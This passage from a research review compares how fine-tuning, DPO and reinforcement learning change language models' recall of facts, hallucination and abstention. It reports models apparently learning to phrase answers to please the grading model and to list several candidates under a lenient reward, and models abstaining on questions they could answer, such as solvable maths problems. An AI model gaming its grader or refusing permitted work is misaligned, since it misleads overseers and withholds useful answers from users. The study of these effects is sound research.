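- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on the reference answers.
- Rejection fine-tuning repeatedly sampled answers from the current model and trained it on correct ones.
- DPO used fixed pairs. The preferred answer was the reference answer, and the rejected one was the wrong answer that the original model gave most often in 16 attempts.
- Reinforcement learning sampled fresh answers throughout training and used a correctness reward of 1 or 0.

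The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, and TriviaQA of trivia questions.

| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 30.2% | 23.5% | 5.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.4% | 29.5% | 29.5% | 5.4% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 65.2% | 36.7% | 27.8% | 5.5% |
| DPO | 64.4% | 30.5% | 24.5% | 5.1% |
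| Reinforcement learning | 69.9% | 46.4% | 31.4% | 4.7% |

On Natural Questions, DPO gained a third of a point, compared with 16 points for reinforcement learning. The other two models showed a similar contrast. Reinforcement learning also raised the score of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 34.6% to 49.6%, so the benefit isn't confined to small models. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the original model improved accuracy only slightly.

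The measured gains may be too high, because the same language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, marked the answers in both training and testing. Yang and colleagues had people check 200 answers, drawn from two datasets and two models. People accepted 56 of the 100 answers given before training and 64 of the 100 given afterwards, a gain of 8. Qwen accepted 45 and 59, a gain of 14. It never accepted an answer that people rejected, but it rejected 11 correct answers before training and only 5 afterwards. These samples are too small for a precise estimate, but they suggest that the models partly learned to word correct answers in a way that Qwen would accept.

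The advantage of reinforcement learning was also much smaller on rare facts. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning by 1.9 points for Llama, 1.7 for OLMo and 0.2 for Qwen. PopQA's questions come from a few templates, such as asking for a work's genre or a person's father. Both methods may have taught the models which answers are common for each template.

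Learning the common answers in a dataset can't fully explain the gains, because they carried over to other datasets. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on one set of questions and tested it on another that shared no facts with the first, accuracy rose for almost every combination that did not involve SimpleQA. The datasets differ in subject and style, so a model that had learned only the common answers in one should have gained little on the others.

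### Which facts the reward brings out

Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question from the original model to see which wrong answers training had corrected. They then looked at the questions the original model got wrong when it gave its most likely response.

| Correct answers in 128 samples before training | Share of these questions answered correctly after training |
|---|---|
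| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

The model had never received a reward for these questions. Training on other questions seems to have improved its recall in general, especially of facts it could already almost recall. The odds rule can't predict this effect because it treats each question separately.

A model can have encoded a fact and still never produce it in 128 samples. If the right answer has a probability of 0.5%, it has a 53% chance of not appearing in any of them. Some of the 6–13% may therefore be facts that the model had encoded but very rarely produced, and others may be lucky guesses.

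Sampling more answers gives further evidence that training mainly raises the probability of answers the model could already produce. The trained model did as well with one or two attempts at each question as the original model did with 16 or 32. The gap between them became much smaller as the number of attempts rose to 256, because the original model could usually produce the right answer given enough tries. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses. A model with no information about a person could easily include the right country of birth among 256 guesses.

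The most useful training questions were the ones the original model found hardest. Yang and colleagues trained separate models on easy, intermediate and hard questions, using the same number of each, and compared them with a model trained on the full dataset. Training on easy questions, which the original model answered correctly in at least 65 of 128 samples, produced 31% of the gain from the full dataset. Training on intermediate questions, with 3 to 64 correct answers, produced 70%. Training on hard questions, with no correct answers, produced 83%, although these made up only about 18% of the training data. A mixture of hard and intermediate questions produced the full gain.

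The training algorithm helps to explain this. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a question and compares the reward for each with the average of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. A correct answer has a larger effect when it is rare. Yang and colleagues sampled five answers at a time. If one is correct, the average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct answer has an advantage of 2 and each wrong answer has −0.5. If four are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of only 0.5. If all five are correct, every advantage is zero and that question has no effect on training.

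The model also had more than one chance to find the right answer, because it answered each question 40 times over eight passes through the training data. An answer with a probability of 0.5% has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 40 attempts, even if training has not yet made it more likely. Once it appears, the reward makes it more likely to appear again. The drift penalty hardly limited this increase, because the researchers set its weight, β, to only 0.001.

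None of the methods helped much on SimpleQA, where the original models answered only 4 to 5% of questions correctly. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of correct answers to reward. But training on the other datasets didn't help with SimpleQA either, even though those datasets provided plenty of rewards. Models of this size may not store many of the facts SimpleQA tests, or may store them too weakly for a general improvement in recall to help.

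### Fresh answers and negative examples

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tried another way to separate recall from new learning. They counted how often the subject and answer of each PopQA question appeared near each other in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. They trained Qwen3 8B on 731 questions whose subject and answer never appeared together, and tested it on 208 whose subject and answer appeared together more than 100 times. The model had failed every question in both sets three times.

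The training questions asked for directors, screenwriters, producers, authors and genres, while the test asked for other things, such as composers, parents and capital cities. The model therefore couldn't raise its test score by learning the common answers to one type of question. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 0 to 10.1%, or 21 questions. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data raised it to 0.96%, or two questions. A model with 30 billion parameters reached 7.1% with reinforcement learning and 0.6% with supervised fine-tuning.

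Some of the 21 facts may not have been very hard to recall. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time, it has a 51% chance of failing three times in a row. The reward also counted a response as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it, and responses could be up to 10,000 tokens long. That could encourage the model to mention several candidate answers. Dolma is only a stand-in for Qwen3's training data, so the counts don't show exactly what the model was trained on.

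Zhang and colleagues then changed one part of the training at a time:

| Training | Source of the answers | Recall on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Reference answers | 0.96% |
| Training on correct answers only | Original model, sampled once | 2.40% |
| Training on correct answers only | Current model, sampled for each batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO | Original model, sampled once | 3.37% |
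| GRPO | Current model, sampled once per pass through the data | 7.69% |
| GRPO | Current model, sampled before every update | 10.1% |

Sampling fresh answers during training mattered much more than using negative examples. With fresh answers, the model did almost as well when it learned only from correct answers as when GRPO also used the wrong ones. Both methods did badly when the answers were sampled only once, at the start.

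Yang and colleagues reached a different conclusion about negative examples because rejection fine-tuning did much worse than reinforcement learning in their experiment. But they sampled new answers only once per pass through the data and trained on one correct answer per question. Zhang and colleagues sampled new answers for every batch, so older samples may explain part of the disadvantage that Yang and colleagues found. The test of 208 questions also can't rule out a modest benefit from negative examples, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost 4 points in favour of training only on correct answers to almost 5 in favour of GRPO.

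Fresh samples reflect changes in the model during training. Suppose the original model names the right composer once in 200 attempts. A fixed dataset of its early answers will probably not contain the name. If training on other questions raises the probability to one in 20, new samples will soon include it, and the model can then learn from its own correct answers.

### Training models to think before recalling

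These rewards can also improve how a model uses its thinking. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA. The model thought before each answer and earned a full point if the answer exactly matched the reference, or half a point if it contained the reference along with other words.

| Test | Before training | Supervised training on correct thoughts and answers | Reinforcement learning |
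|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

The supervised version learned from successful attempts that the researchers collected once from the original model. It improved less than the version that kept generating new attempts, in line with the results of Zhang and colleagues. The gain from reinforcement learning on SimpleQA was not statistically significant.

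For these figures, another model extracted a single answer from each response and then marked it. Exact-match scores rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6% on TriviaQA, because the trained model had also learned to answer in the expected form. Without the extraction step, this change in format would have looked like a large improvement in recall.

It isn't clear what the model learned to do differently. Its thoughts became slightly longer, from an average of 94 tokens to 107, and the researchers saw no consistent improvement in its reasoning. When training turned a wrong answer into a right one, the correct answer often just appeared earlier in the thoughts.

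Thinking has a more obvious use when facts belong to a hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues asked models for the meaning of medical code 57.95, which stands for the replacement of a urinary catheter. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 worked from the chapter to the range of codes to the procedure. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but less training in reasoning, tended to answer directly and scored 24 points lower on a multiple-choice test of such codes. When the prompt told both models to go through the hierarchy, the gap fell to 7.5 points, so the weaker model could recall many of the codes with guidance. The two models differ in several stages of training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from reinforcement learning.

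Copying another model's reasoning was less effective. Zhang and colleagues examined 40 wrong answers from a Qwen model trained on responses by DeepSeek-R1. In 80% of them, the model wrote words like "wait", as if to correct itself, but kept its first guess.

### Were the comparisons to blame?

The DPO pairs in Yang and colleagues' experiments did not come from human raters. The preferred answer was always correct, so the labels contained no factual mistakes. DPO differed from reinforcement learning in that the pairs were fixed and the preferred answers came from the dataset instead of the model. The results therefore don't prove that correctness rewards can improve recall but preferences can't.

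DPO did not even improve accuracy on the questions used for training. One likely reason is that its objective depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers in a pair. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.1% and the most common wrong answer 40%. If training cuts the wrong answer to 4% and leaves the right one unchanged, the right answer becomes ten times more likely relative to the wrong one. The other 36 percentage points go to other answers, which may all be wrong. Training on fixed pairs never penalises the next most common wrong answer, which would soon appear in a new pair if pairs were built from fresh samples.

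Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, describe the same weakness. Their method applies DPO to base models during an extra stage of pretraining to lower the probability of popular wrong answers. It also includes ordinary next-word prediction on the correct answers, so their probability has to rise. The table gives results for Qwen3 4B.

| Training | PopQA | Facts from Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
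| None | 13.1% | 20.7% |
| DPO alone | 9.7% | 33.8% |
| Next-word prediction alone | 30.0% | 37.4% |
| Preference training in repeated rounds | 32.5% | 30.2% |
| DPO and next-word prediction together | 37.7% | 46.2% |

DPO alone made the model worse on PopQA but much better on the Wikidata facts, which covered subjects such as the colour or material of an object, so fixed pairs can work in some conditions. However, Liu and colleagues trained on essentially all of PopQA and describe no separate test questions. Their experiment seems to measure how well a model learns the answers it is given, rather than how well it recalls facts that were not in the training data. For example, before training, the model gave a probability of about 10⁻³² to the correct answer when asked what Yungay is the capital of. It would never have produced that answer by chance, so the answer had to come from the training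 data.

Experiments on other tasks also suggest that training on fixed pairs limits improvement. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) compares two versions of DPO for summarising text. In one, the model being trained generated new pairs in each round and a reward model labelled them, which led to large gains. The other kept using the first round's pairs, and it soon stopped improving and then got worse. The task didn't involve recalling facts, so the size of the benefit may not carry over.

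For a short question with one right answer, a comparison can contain the same information as a correctness reward. If GRPO uses two answers per question and only one is right, it makes the right answer more likely and the wrong one less likely. If both are right or both are wrong, it does nothing. A judge who knows the answer could give the same feedback by choosing the right answer or declaring a tie. So in principle, DPO with fresh pairs and reliable labels could also improve recall.

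Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, provide some evidence on reinforcement learning with fresh answers and a reward model based on human preferences. They first gave each model supervised fine-tuning, and then used GRPO on about 7,500 prompts from real conversations. They tested the models on PopQA and on three chat benchmarks. These are the results for models that answered without thinking:

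| Starting model | PopQA before | PopQA after | Chat score before | Chat score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 26.4 | 24.5 | 7.1 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 31.1 | 31.8 | 18.5 | 35.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 21.1 | 24.4 | 12.0 | 31.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 21.1 | 21.9 | 17.1 | 31.8 |

The chat scores rose by an average of 19 points and the PopQA scores by less than one. With thinking, the changes on PopQA ranged from −0.2 to +1.5 points. The supervised stage had a larger effect on one model, the instruction-tuned Llama, whose score fell from 36.4 to 31.1 before reinforcement learning began.

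The reward model therefore made these models much better at conversation but did little to improve their recall of rare facts. But Bhaskar and colleagues trained on general requests, such as essay outlines and meal plans, rather than short factual questions, so their result shows only how little recall improved as a side effect. To test whether human preferences can improve recall directly, researchers could repeat the experiment by Yang and colleagues with new pairs of answers, using an answer key to label the pairs for one copy of the model and human raters to label them for another.

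## Training models to admit what they do not know

Feedback can teach a model not to invent a birthday it has not learned, provided it favours "I don't know" on questions the model tends to get wrong without discouraging it from answering those it can. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that such training can work, though the trained models usually give fewer correct answers or less detail.

### Where a tuned model's guesses come from

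*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) offers an account of how fine-tuned models learn to guess. Fine-tuning data usually includes some questions whose answers the model has not encoded. The model can still reduce its average training error on these questions by learning one response that suits the whole group. It then gives that response whenever it gets an unfamiliar question.

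Researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one copy's training data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly across A, B, C and D. In another's, half of those answers were B and half were C. Both copies favoured the right answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's guesses approached an even spread across all four letters, and the second copy's approached an even split between B and C.

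The same thing happened with "I don't know" answers on TriviaQA. A copy of the model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A copy trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more often as familiarity fell. A control copy was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to random questions, and its abstention rate did not depend on familiarity. The choice of questions labeled "I don't know", rather than their number, therefore teaches a model when to abstain. This also fits the FLAME pilot, in which a model trained on details it didn't know began adding unsupported claims.

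Kang and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, giving it 2 points for a right answer and deducting 3 for a wrong one. When they also deducted 3 points for abstaining, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, but it abstained when there was no penalty for doing so.

### A separate reward for abstaining

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a training method using GRPO and compared two rewards. A two-way reward gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". Their three-way reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

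The table works out the advantage of each answer, its reward measured against the group's average, in three possible groups of five.

| Group of five answers | Two-way reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 1 "I don't know", 3 wrong | Right 2, "I don't know" −0.5, wrong −0.5 | Right 1.75, "I don't know" 0.5, wrong −0.75 |
| 1 "I don't know", 4 wrong | All 0 | "I don't know" 2, wrong −0.5 |
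| 4 right, 1 "I don't know" | Right 0.5, "I don't know" −2 | Right 0.5, "I don't know" −2 |

The two-way reward never favours abstaining and counts against it whenever the group contains a right answer, so over many questions the model stops abstaining. The three-way reward strongly favours "I don't know" when every attempt at an answer fails, but discourages it when the model usually gets the question right.

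Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. They report that the three-way reward cut hallucinations by 28.9% and raised truthfulness by 21.1% compared with the two-way reward. Truthfulness here means the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Both figures are differences in percentage points, and they match the averages for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents:

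| Llama 3.1 8B, average of four tests | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without documents, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Without documents, two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Without documents, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| With documents, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With documents, two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With documents, three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

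The three-way reward's whole advantage over the two-way reward came from abstaining. With documents, it produced 28.9 points fewer wrong answers than the two-way reward, but also 7.8 points fewer right ones. Compared with the untrained model, it increased right answers only when the model had documents to read. When the model had to answer from memory, accuracy fell by about a point. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy fell further, from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

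There is good evidence that the model trained with the three-way reward abstained on the right questions. On a subset of CRAG that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the two-way reward was wrong nearly every time. The untrained model already had some of this ability. It made fewer errors and abstained more often when Wei and colleagues sampled more answers and took the most common one. Training with the two-way reward mostly removed that effect.

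They also varied the reward for abstaining, which changes how confident the model must be for answering to pay.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right on CRAG | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gives the highest truthfulness score. But that score uses the same point values as the training reward, so it was likely to favour this setting. A service that answers questions about drug doses might reasonably choose 0.5.

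DPO on fixed pairs did much worse than the three-way reward, with an average truthfulness score of −10.1 compared with 25.6. As with recall, fresh answers helped. Building new pairs from the current model's answers raised the score to 12.6 after three rounds, but it fell to −2.0 after a fourth.

### Correcting the preference data

When a rater prefers a fluent false answer to a plain true one, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model toward the false one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fix, F-DPO, which adds a true-or-false label to each answer.

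The researchers started from Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, and had GPT-4o-mini label every answer as true or false. They also had a language model insert two or three errors into copies of correct answers. Whenever the preferred answer was false and the rejected one was true, they swapped the two. The final 45,000 pairs consisted of 20,000 with a true answer preferred to a false one, 15,000 with two true answers and 10,000 with two false ones.

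F-DPO also changes the training objective. Let m be the amount by which training has raised the log odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. DPO minimises −log σ(βm), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. F-DPO minimises

−log σ(β × (m − λΔ))

where Δ is 1 if the preferred answer is true and the rejected one false, and 0 otherwise. For pairs with the same label, this is ordinary DPO. For the others, the main experiments set λ to 100, so training has to multiply the odds by e¹⁰⁰ before the loss falls to where an ordinary pair starts. That is less extreme than it sounds, since for answers of 300 tokens it means a factor of about 1.4 per token. It keeps these pairs influential long after ordinary DPO would have moved on.

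Chaduvula and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models on held-out prompts. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 10, and answers scoring below 5 counted as hallucinations.

| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
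| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO every time, though Gemma 2 2B still ended up worse than it began. Swapping the labels and adding the margin both contributed. For Qwen 2.5 14B, swapping alone gave a rate of 3.6%, and the margin alone gave 3.2%.

These figures probably overstate the gain in accuracy. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so a model could score higher by matching GPT-4o-mini's judgement. On a sample, however, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.8. The scores also reflect more than factual accuracy. When one prompt asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, the ordinary DPO model began to comply and scored 1, while the F-DPO model objected and scored 9. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of general prompts,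 hallucination rates were already low for most models and changed little. For Qwen3 8B, which gained the most on the held-out prompts, the rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%.

TruthfulQA, which tests whether models reject common misconceptions, gives firmer evidence because it has a fixed answer key. Qwen 2.5 14B chose the right option 58.5% of the time after F-DPO, compared with 50.0% before and 47.2% after ordinary DPO. None of the tests measures how many rare facts the model could recall, so F-DPO's main demonstrated benefit is fewer false answers.

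### Leaving out the doubtful claim

When a model writes a biography and the person's birthday is uncertain, it should usually leave out the birthday and keep the rest, rather than answer only "I don't know." Training this behavior directly requires a score for each claim, but the reward model may not have encoded the facts needed to judge those claims.

Kang and colleagues found a way to make such a reward model cautious about unfamiliar claims. They built the reward model on Llama 2 7B and trained one version on answers written by GPT-3.5. Some of these answers contained true claims that the model couldn't verify, so it learned that unfamiliar claims can deserve high scores, and it greatly overrated answers about obscure subjects. They trained a second version on Llama 2 7B's own answers, in which claims about unfamiliar subjects were mostly false, and this version gave unfamiliar claims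 low scores.

They then used each reward model to train Llama 2 7B to write biographies and plot summaries. Both led to about the same number of true claims, but the cautious one led to far fewer false ones. After supervised training alone, the model wrote a summary of the film *The Whales of August* set in an invented town, with named actors. After reinforcement learning with the cautious reward model, it wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine. A reward model can therefore discourage a wrong date without having learned the right one. But it may also discourage a true date that it can't verify.

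If a reward only penalises false claims, a model can score well by saying very little. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, address this with KLCF, a method that also rewards coverage. They sampled eight answers to each prompt from the base model, split them into claims and checked each claim against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, became a checklist for that prompt. They also trained a small reward model on the supported and refuted claims to judge truthfulness. During reinforcement learning, the model earned credit for including checklist facts, for not contradicting them, and for making claims that the reward model judged true. Smaller reward terms covered general quality, format and length.

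The table shows what each part does for Qwen 2.5 14B. Precision is the share of claims that a source supports. Recall compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32 for LongWiki and 64 for LongFact.

| Factual reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall | LongFact precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 66.1% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 68.5% |
| Checklist only | 67.8% | 42.4% | 72.9% | 67.2% |
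| Truthfulness only | 36.9% | 72.4% | 63.3% | 79.3% |
| Both | 68.1% | 55.2% | 77.6% | 70.4% |

Trained with the truthfulness reward alone, the model was far more precise but lost almost half its recall on LongWiki. A judge preferred its LongFact answers to the base model's only 37% of the time, compared with 95% for the model trained with the combined reward.

KLCF is unusual in raising both the number and the share of correct claims. However, the checklist contains only facts that the base model wrote in at least one of eight attempts, and Li and colleagues say the method isn't meant to teach new ones. Longer answers also help recall. On LongFact, recall rose by 16 points and precision by only 2, so the answers probably contained at least as many false claims as before. On LongWiki, the number of false claims almost certainly fell.

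### Fewer errors by saying less

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, ran into the problem of short answers directly. For long answers, their main reward was 1 if the supplied or retrieved text supported every claim and 0 otherwise, with small penalties for poor formatting and for thin content. Multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were correct gives the number of true and false claims per answer:

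| Model and test | True claims before | True claims after | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, FActScore biographies | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| MiMo 7B, FActScore biographies | 3.8 | 3.1 | 15.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, LongFact | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| MiMo 7B, LongFact | 19.7 | 14.5 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

False claims fell sharply, but true claims also fell sharply in three of the four cases. On LongFact, the models dropped about 5 or 6 true claims along with about 2 false ones. Refusals inflate some of the other scores. The trained Qwen model declined about 30% of the biography questions. The share of answers without errors rose from 5% to 44%, but this measure counts an answer with no claims as correct.

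An all-or-nothing reward favours short answers even if it treats every error-free answer alike. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* proposes a similar reward, which gives 1 to any answer that doesn't contradict retrieved evidence. The paper proves that training lowers the probability of answers with errors without changing the relative probabilities of error-free answers, which should protect the model's other abilities. But short answers are more often free of errors. Suppose a model writes 5 claims half the time and 20 claims the other half, and each claim has a 95% chance of being right. If training removed every answer with an error, 68% of the remaining answers would have 5 claims.

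Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, a judge compared each answer with the original model's and rewarded the more informative one. This didn't produce more claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the shorter ones. The second rewarded the number of claims directly, which made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the options tested. Counting verified facts, as KLCF does, seems more promising than counting all claims.

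### Too much caution

Training for abstention can also make a model decline questions it could have answered. As a comparison, Wei and colleagues used R-Tuning, an earlier method that relabels questions the model can't answer with "I don't know" and then applies supervised fine-tuning. They relabelled a question if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. Without documents, R-Tuning cut Qwen 2.5 7B's wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3%, but also cut its right answers from 22.7% to 9.8%. A model trained this way on CRAG abstained on 91% of school mathematics problems, though it had solved 83% of them before the training. With the three-way reward, the model abstained on under 3% and solved 85%.

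The three-way reward can also fail if the checker is poor. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right. A check that rejects correct answers because of their wording lowers the expected reward for answering, so the model learns to abstain.

Even a model that abstains only when it is probably wrong will withhold some useful guesses. Suppose a mechanic wants the part number for an old pump and can check any suggestion against a catalogue in seconds. A guess with a 30% chance of being right would be useful, but the three-way reward trains the model to withhold it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* trains a model to state the probability that it is right and to abstain only when that probability is below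 a threshold the user sets. The model can also flag individual doubtful claims instead of withholding the whole answer, so the mechanic could still see the part number, marked as uncertain.

The learned caution may also depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they left the instruction out of the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation.

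### The hallucination tax

Rewarding a model for correct answers to reasoning problems can make it less likely to decline questions it cannot answer. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on competition mathematics and found that refusals of unanswerable questions fell by 80% or more in some cases. In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the model must find the erased number from the average of the rest. Song and colleagues removed the condition that the integers start at 1, which left too little information to solve the problem. The trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

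In ordinary training of this kind, every problem has an answer, so refusing never earns a reward. Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusal on those. For Qwen 2.5 7B, refusals rose from 1% to 73% on unanswerable mathematics problems and from 1% to 94% on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Accuracy stayed at 70% on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, but fell from 55% to 47% on a set of 40 competition problems. All the answerable questions tested were in mathematics, so the results don't show how many ordinary factual questions the model had begun to refuse.

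Li and Ng's *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) addresses errors in a model's reasoning. A reward based only on the final answer does not penalize false statements in the steps leading to it, so their method, FSPO, also rewards factual accuracy at each step. It produced more factual reasoning than plain GRPO and did better on a mathematics test and a hallucination test. Adding more factual questions to the training data eventually lowered mathematics scores.

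Wang and colleagues had less success when they checked every reasoning step. This improved results on questions about a supplied text but worsened them on LongFact, possibly because the judge treated tentative steps as false claims. Checking a summary of the reasoning gave more balanced results. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) argues more broadly that most of these methods rely on outside knowledge to detect errors and reveal little about how errors arise during reasoning.

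The tax also appears outside mathematics and long reasoning. In the TruthRL experiments without documents, the two-way reward raised Llama's rate of right answers by 4.6 points and its rate of wrong answers by 10.2, because the model stopped abstaining. Such a reward can therefore improve recall while making a model less reliable.

A small reward for refusing can avoid that trade-off, at least on familiar kinds of question. For short questions, Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. On TriviaQA, Qwen3 4B's right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%, and its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%. During MiMo's training, wrong answers fell quickly in the first 40 steps, and most of the increase in right answers came later. However, the training data included other TriviaQA questions, and part of the increase may come from learning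 to give answers in the expected form. On SimpleQA, whose facts are much harder for small models, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, while its right answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%.

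## Questions outside the training domain and across several domains

People use "cross-domain" for two problems. In transfer, a model is trained to be accurate in one field and then asked about another, as when a model trained on biographies gets a question about the Panama Canal. In composition, answering a question requires facts from two fields, as when a pilot's question about antihistamines involves both medicine and aviation. A model could do well at transfer and badly at composition, so the two should be tested separately.

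### From biographies to other questions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, trained the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B only on biographies of famous people. Each model wrote several biographies per person, and the researchers paired those with higher FActScores against those with lower ones, which gave about 2,700 pairs per model. They trained copies of each model on these pairs with DPO and four related methods (RSO, IPO, KTO and CPO) that use different training objectives.

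The tests covered 44 new biographies, 100 open-ended requests on other topics, 946 short questions about people and things, and 986 questions with false premises, such as why Albert Einstein was awarded the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (his prize was for 1921). The table gives FActScores for the long answers (the biographies and open-ended requests) and accuracy for the two sets of questions.

| Model | Biographies | Open-ended topics | False premises | Short questions | Average |
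|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, before | 82.1 | 60.4 | 23.0 | 68.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 2, DPO | 87.4 | 62.4 | 36.2 | 65.1 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3, before | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3, DPO | 91.9 | 72.3 | 56.0 | 70.2 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3, RSO | 89.8 | 70.9 | 47.3 | 70.8 | 69.7 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that performance outside biographies rose slightly or fell by at most 8.47%. That figure is the drop in Llama 3's average across four tests with RSO, and the average includes biographies. Scores on some individual tests changed much more. RSO cut Llama 3's accuracy on false premises by 36 points, while all five methods raised Llama 2's, by up to 21 points. Accuracy on short questions fell in all ten combinations of model and method. Scores on open-ended topics changed by at most four points.

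### Too little change or the wrong change

The researchers considered two explanations for the poor transfer. In under-alignment, training hardly changes how the model answers unfamiliar requests. In over-alignment, the model learns patterns from the training data that are unrelated to accuracy, such as vague praise of the person being described.

To decide between the explanations, the researchers took answers from the tuned Llama 2 and gave the original model the text before each token. A token counted as shifted if the original model ranked it lower than the tuned model did. Shifted tokens were about a third as common in answers on open-ended topics as in biographies, so the researchers blamed under-alignment.

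This is good evidence for open-ended topics, where the scores barely moved. It doesn't explain the results on false premises, which the token test didn't cover. DPO and RSO cut Llama 3's accuracy there by 27 points or more, which training that left its behaviour almost unchanged could not have done. The researchers also found that adding more biography pairs sharply lowered Llama 2's accuracy on short questions, which is hard to explain if the training was too weak. Over-alignment seems a more likely explanation for both losses.

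To fix this, the researchers added preferences about single facts, which they call atomic preferences. ChatGPT split the biographies into separate facts, and the researchers asked the model several times whether each one was true. When its answers disagreed, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. They added 2,063 of these pairs to each model's biography data and reported an average improvement of 3.45%. In the published scores, the average gain is about 3.4 points over the untuned models and about 4.1 points over the same methods without the extra pairs.

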